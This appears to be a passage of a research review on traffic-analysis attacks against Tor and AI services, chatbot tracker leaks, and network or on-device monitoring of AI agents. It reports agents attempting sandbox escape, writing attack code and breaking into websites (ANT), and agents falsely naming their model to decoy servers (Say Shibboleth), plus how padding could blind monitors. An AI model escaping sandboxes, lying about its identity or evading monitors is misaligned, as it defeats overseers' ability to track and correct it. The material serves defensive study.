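Website fingerprinting researchers have argued about laboratory results for years, and some have tested the attack on Tor's real traffic. Tor sends each connection through three relays run by volunteers. The user's address is visible only at the first relay, and the website only at the last. An attacker who runs the first relay, or watches the line leading to it, therefore has to infer the website from the pattern of traffic.

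Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, trained a classifier on genuine traffic at a last relay, where they could see which website each user was visiting. The classifier was more than 95% accurate at recognising five popular websites, but less than 80% accurate with 25 websites and less than 60% with 100. They concluded that an attacker probably couldn't monitor more than a small set of sites.

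Real traffic was much messier than laboratory traffic. For *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) recorded 13.9 million circuits, or paths through the Tor network, over 13 weeks in 2023. The median circuit carried at most 10.5 kilobytes of content, far too little for a typical web page, and about 80% of the 1.14 million domains appeared only once. They also surveyed 28 laboratory datasets. Nearly all of these came from automated browsers, mostly loading popular home pages, and none had realistic base rates.

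A later experiment was more favourable to the attacker. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) ran a first relay and used real people's traffic, which they did not try to identify, as the background. They added their own visits to 103 target pages. After training on visits from Australia, the best classifier recognised visits from Canada with 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall when there were ten ordinary visits for each target visit.

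Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the setup used by Cherubin and colleagues put the attacker at a disadvantage. At the last relay, an attacker sees only a website's domain, so pages with very different traffic share one label. Delays between the relays also change the traffic pattern. An attacker interested in particular pages can avoid both problems by visiting those pages and recording the traffic at the first relay. An eavesdropper on an AI service can do much the same by asking it questions from an ordinary account, so the result is evidence that messy background traffic alone would not defeat these attacks.

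The base-rate problem remains. When trained with a larger background set, the best classifier reached 90% recall with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Its precision would be about 80% with 100 ordinary visits for each target visit, but only about 4% with 10,000. Shadbeh and colleagues are also more careful than McDonald and Bar Or about small counts. When they see fewer than ten false alarms, they replace the measured rate with a cautious upper estimate.

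The target visits were still artificial. A script opened one page, waited for it to load and closed the browser. The researchers also kept only about 1% of the real circuits recorded before Tor began splitting traffic, discarding mainly those too short to be a visit to one of the target pages. A real attacker could discard those too, but couldn't make users open one page at a time and wait for it to load, as the script did.

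### How fingerprints fail with distance and time

Patterns in packet timing carried over to another network much less well than patterns in packet order. The classifier that did best when trained on traffic from Australia and tested on traffic from Canada used only the direction of each packet. Two newer classifiers that relied heavily on timing had beaten it on a standard laboratory dataset, but their F1 scores across networks were 0.05 and 0.01. Both scored above 0.95 when the training data included visits from both countries.

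Topic classifiers for AI services should lose less accuracy on a different network if they rely on message sizes, much as Wei and colleagues found with speculative decoding. Padding hides message sizes, so an eavesdropper facing a padded service has to depend more on timing and would probably need training recordings from a connection similar to the victim's. A busy server creates the same kind of noise for cache attacks, as Abu Bakar found.

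Fingerprints also become less accurate over time. Shadbeh and colleagues trained five classifiers and tested them again on new recordings two and six months later. The best F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 and then to 0.75, mostly because the classifier missed more of the target pages as they changed. Its positive answers stayed fairly reliable, although precision fell from 98.9% to 85.7%.

Websites mostly change gradually, but an AI provider can replace a model or alter its streaming in a day. Such a change may explain why Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing. An eavesdropper can retrain a classifier, but McDonald and Bar Or needed about a week on a cloud machine to collect the data for one provider. A state could easily do this for a few services, but a trader following one takeover might find the classifier out of date before the deal is announced.

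### Mixed traffic and long conversations

Laboratory recordings usually contain one interaction at a time, with a known beginning and end, as in the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues. Real users open several tabs and leave programs running. This difference may matter less than it seems. Shadbeh and colleagues repeated their test using only traffic timing, without the labels that let a relay separate one page load from another, and the best F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.92.

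That test still kept each user's traffic separate. A law firm's internet provider may see dozens of associates behind one address. It can usually tell their encrypted connections apart by port number, but it doesn't know which associate is using each one. A VPN merges all the connections into one tunnel. None of the AI experiments described so far tested a classifier on a shared office line.

Classifiers also have to handle subjects that weren't in their training data. Bar Or informally tried asking about money and about laundry machines, and the classifier correctly flagged neither. This was a sensible check, but a few questions can't establish a false-alarm rate, and a question about bank secrecy would have been a harder test.

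Long conversations give an eavesdropper more evidence, but they may also be harder to classify. Each reply depends on what came before, so the tenth answer in a conversation may not resemble an answer to the same question asked alone. A single sensitive question during a long editing session might also barely change the overall traffic pattern.

### Has anyone used these attacks?

None of the research discussed so far documents a state, company or criminal using traffic analysis or cache timing to spy on users of an AI service. In their podcast interview, McDonald and Bar Or described governments and internet providers as plausible attackers but named no case.

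The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety from passive attacks, since users can't notice someone recording their traffic. It is slightly stronger evidence of safety from active attacks, which leave traces in a provider's logs or in a published skill or link, though someone would still have to look for them.

People have stolen AI conversations by simpler means. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of malicious browser extensions that took conversations from ten AI platforms. Such an extension can read the text on the screen, so it needs no classifier.

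### Easier ways to learn the same thing

Many chatbot websites also send information about conversations to advertisers and analytics companies, through the tracking scripts these companies use across the web. The scripts routinely collect the page's title, which on a chatbot website is often a short summary of what the user asked.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026, using free accounts and accepting any cookies. They asked each one a few prepared questions and searched the outgoing traffic for the question and the conversation's title. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts.

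| | General chatbots | Education, health and legal chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent the conversation's title to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Sent the title, and also sent the user's email address to a tracker | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

Google and Meta received most of the titles and prompts from the general chatbots. One health chatbot sent a tracker the researchers' test message, which began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". A legal assistant called AI Lawyer sent the conversation's title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Some services sent only a hash of the email address, but a company that already has the address can compute the same hash and match the two.

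The count of 21 includes some milder cases, such as two role-playing services where the title was just the name of the character the user was talking to. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers before Bekos and colleagues ran a follow-up test. The study covers only websites, not mobile apps or business accounts.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested nine of the largest services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found similar leaks. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. On several services, anyone with a conversation's web address could read the whole conversation without logging in, including any tracker that received the address.

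A tracker that receives titles and prompts learns far more than an eavesdropper with a topic classifier. It gets the subject of every conversation in words, without false alarms, and often the user's identity too. Advertising companies that already receive this data have little reason to analyse packet sizes.

An internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi still has to rely on inference, because the messages to trackers are encrypted too. The same is true of a government with no legal power over the AI company or the trackers, though a government with that power could demand the records instead. Another customer of the same AI service also can't see the trackers' data and can only time its own requests.

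The trader's best route depends on how the law firm uses AI. If an associate used a free legal chatbot, a chat title such as "Norvane Marine takeover approvals" might reach an advertising company, but the trader would still have to get it from that company. If the firm used a business service without trackers, the trader would need to watch the connection and rely on a classifier that could be wrong. The job would be easier if the firm used an agent, since its website visits and tool calls can reveal the target's name.

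## Can defenders use the same signals, and what would hiding them cost?

The law firm also has reasons to watch its own network. An associate might give a client's documents to an agent that nobody approved, or an approved agent might start doing something harmful. The firm could decrypt and read all the traffic, but then its security staff would see confidential work from every case and anything employees had asked about their health or pay. It could instead try to supervise agents by watching only the size, timing and destination of their traffic.

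### Spotting misuse from traffic alone

*ANT* measures how much an administrator could learn this way. It uses recordings of 3,114 runs by agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 20 kinds of task. Seventeen kinds were ordinary work, such as fixing bugs or checking scientific claims. The other three were misuse: writing attack code, trying to escape from a restricted environment (a sandbox), and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website.

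The researchers then tested 13 existing methods, eight from website fingerprinting and five for classifying encrypted traffic in general. They masked network addresses so that no method could memorise destinations. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| What the method had to identify | Methods tested | Accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a run was misuse | 13 | 90.4% to 98.1% | 90.4% |
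| Which of five kinds of work it was | 13 | 43.1% to 72.7% | 34.4% |
| Which of 47 groups an action belonged to | 8 | 35.5% to 46.2% | 25.1% |

The scores for misuse look best but are the most misleading, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were misuse. A method that never raised an alarm would be right 90.4% of the time. The weakest method was also right 90.4% of the time, but it caught three of the 20 misuse runs. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 and raised two false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were misuse, its error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

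Four methods caught nearly every website break-in but neither of the other two kinds of misuse. A break-in sends scans and attack attempts across the network, which look different from normal work. An agent writing attack code exchanges text with its model and runs commands, much as it would when writing harmless code. The harm is in the code, which encryption hides. The traffic may still show repeated attempts to get past a restriction. Four other methods did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse.

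Even those methods might fail on a new kind of misuse, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same three kinds. The 3,114 runs covered only 659 distinct assignments, so the training data probably included other runs of many of the test assignments.

In the second test, the methods often confused answering general questions with assessing scientific evidence, because an agent searches, reads and summarises in both. In the third, the ten most common groups made up 72% of the actions but at least 91% of each method's correct answers. The researchers also made this test easier by using the agents' own logs to mark where each action began. An administrator watching only the network would not have those logs.

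### Finding unapproved agents on the computer itself

A company may first want to know which agents its employees are running. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes Agent Detector, a program that scans a Windows computer every hour. It checks running programs and their connections, recently looked-up site names, configuration files, installed software and Windows's record of past activity. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. To catch home-made agents, it looks for a program that is connected to a known model service and has started a command line.

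The connection's destination matters because many agents have what the researchers call a behavioural twin, a program that acts the same way but connects to something else. Suppose one script runs commands while keeping a connection open to a language model, and another runs commands while keeping a connection open to a library of software packages. A detector that ignores the destination must flag both scripts or neither.

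The researchers tested this on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three twins. They ran everything five times and used the majority result.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script with a web connection and a command line | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command line | 10 | 4 |
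| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector's perfect score is less reliable than it looks, because it missed two of the agents in two of the five runs, and the researchers had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on five of these cases. It raised no false alarms in nine tests, but at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%.

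The timing of the scans also helped, because each took place within about half a minute of an agent starting, while the computer still had a record of the site names it had looked up. For services that share addresses with unrelated websites, that record lasted between one and five minutes. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept a single connection to such a service open all afternoon. In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

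The researchers treat network monitoring as one source among several because its blind spots differ from those of the others. A monitor at the office can detect a connection to a model but not which program opened it. It misses laptops used at home without the company's VPN and models that run entirely on a laptop. Analysing packet sizes could add information, and the researchers accept that the timing of streamed answers might distinguish some agents from their twins. But they consider inferring topics from traffic too close to reading content. Their detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or files, because the company wants to know which agent someone uses, not what they ask it.

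### Recognising an automated intruder

A defender can't install a detector on an attacker's computer, so when an AI agent breaks into a system, the defender sees only the requests and commands that arrive there. The defender also can't question the agent's model directly, as LLMmap requires. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make the agent's requests more revealing.

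One decoy is an MCP server that appears to hold access keys for electrical substations. To get them, the agent must name its model and write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. Agents often give false names at first. Thirteen of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. The decoy rejects common false names, and the researchers accept the first plausible name it does not reject. If there is none, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

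| What the defender identifies | Evidence | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 15 models | Names the agent gives | 84% to 90% | 7% |
| One of 15 models | Writing style | 36% to 54% | 7% |
| One of 15 models | Both | 90% to 92% | 7% |
| One of four harnesses | How it handles requests and their results | 92% | 25% |

Identifying the model therefore depends mostly on the agent giving its real name. When the researchers told six models to lie about their names, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The style classifier still identified the right model in 77% of the runs that gave a false name, though these six models were easier to identify than the full set. The researchers suggest trusting a name only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This rule worked in their test because none of the false names belonged to a model in their collection. It would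 fail if an attacker claimed to be one of those models.

A harness is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. To identify the harness, another decoy leaks passwords. Some harnesses partly mask passwords before the model reads them, so the form in which a password comes back is a clue. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits, and checks whether the harness sends several requests at once or one by one. These clues come from how the harness works, so telling the model to lie about its name would not remove them.

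The defender learns which software carried out an attack but not who was behind it. That is enough to track the same tools across attacks and to test defences against them. In one campaign, investigators could identify the model and harness only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the session logs. A small deployment of the decoys has since recorded real attacks, including one that Pasquini and colleagues attribute to a model and harness they had never tested.

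Decoy servers intrude little on ordinary users, who have no reason to visit them. But a hostile website could use similar requests to identify the model and harness behind a visitor's agent.

### How much would hiding traffic blind a defender?

Padding and shaping affect everyone who watches a network, including its security team. The clearest measurement of this is from outside AI. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) tests a system that matches traffic across connections to detect intruders who hop from one computer to another. The system still worked well when the intruder only added dummy packets, but became almost useless when the intruder also delayed packets and doubled the traffic.

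Something similar probably applies to agents, although *ANT* did not test this. Its most accurate method for detecting misuse, Tik-Tok, uses only the direction and timing of packets. Light padding, which adds a few random bytes to each message, would hardly change either, so the method should still work mostly as well for both eavesdroppers and employers. Sending packets at a constant rate would remove most of the information it uses.

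A provider that shaped its own traffic would also hide the part that helps an administrator most, which is the traffic between agent and model. When the researchers retrained eight methods on only this traffic, the methods' average accuracy at recognising the kind of work rose by 5.6 percentage points.

Hiding the server's name hinders defenders looking for unapproved agents more than hiding packet sizes does. Encrypted Client Hello, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in March 2026, hides that name from both a company's network monitor and a government censor.

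### The case for each side

Many companies rely on network monitoring to detect intrusions and fraud, and some have had trouble moving to the latest version of TLS, according to *Now Available*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST. The guide it announces, Newhouse's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (2025), shows companies how to inspect encrypted traffic to servers in their own data centres. A network monitor also covers phones and visitors' laptops, where the company can't install software. An intruder who takes over a laptop can switch off the detection software on it, but not a monitor elsewhere on the network.

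Moriarty and Morton (2018), in *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators*, add that network operators who lose visibility may look for worse ways to regain it. They cite internet providers that blocked email encryption so that messages travelled in readable form.

The same document restates the IETF's position that pervasive monitoring is an attack. A classifier works as well for anyone else who can record the traffic. If an employer can use one to find unapproved agents, a government can use it to find people who reach a banned AI service through a VPN. *ANT* acknowledges that attackers could use these methods to infer users' private activities. People who face censorship also need to disguise their traffic, and *Extended Abstract* (2026) describes Shaperd, a traffic shaper for the kind of encrypted connections that many of them use. Weakening such tools to help employers would expose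 those people too.

Moriarty and Morton distinguish companies that own the data on their networks, or have explicit agreements to monitor it, from service providers that may be violating users' privacy. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on ownership and consent, and padding affects both kinds of observer in the same way.

### Monitoring the computer and hiding the traffic

Defenders could monitor agents on the computer, with its owner's knowledge, and hide the agents' traffic on the network. Moriarty and Morton suggest that some new monitoring methods could rely on the endpoints of a connection. The law firm could run a detector on each associate's laptop and send all AI traffic through a shaped tunnel. The trader and the internet provider would then see very little, while the firm would still know which agents were running. The detector could often find a service's name in the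 laptop's records even if Encrypted Client Hello hid it on the network.

This would work less well for detecting misuse, because Agent Detector can show that an agent is running but not that it is writing attack code. The firm could check the agent's logs, but these contain the confidential text it wanted to avoid reading. If the firm's own gateway shaped the traffic, its security team could analyse the traffic before it entered the tunnel. This setup needs a matching gateway at the other end, and it wouldn't help if the AI provider had already shaped its replies.

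A monitoring program with full access to a laptop could read far more than a network monitor can, so employees' privacy depends on the program's designers limiting what it reads. The firm owns the laptop and may know about the monitoring when the employee using it does not. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes Microsoft's guidance for a competing product, which scans silently and doesn't notify users. Agent Detector instead shows employees which tools it found and asks them to acknowledge the company's policy. It repeats the notice as long as an unapproved agent remains, but doesn't block anything.

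In France, an employer must tell employees about such monitoring in advance, and a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council. The researchers do not treat a click on the notice as consent, because an employee can rarely refuse freely. They also warn that hourly findings together show when each person works with an agent, so a company has to decide how long to keep those records and who may see them.
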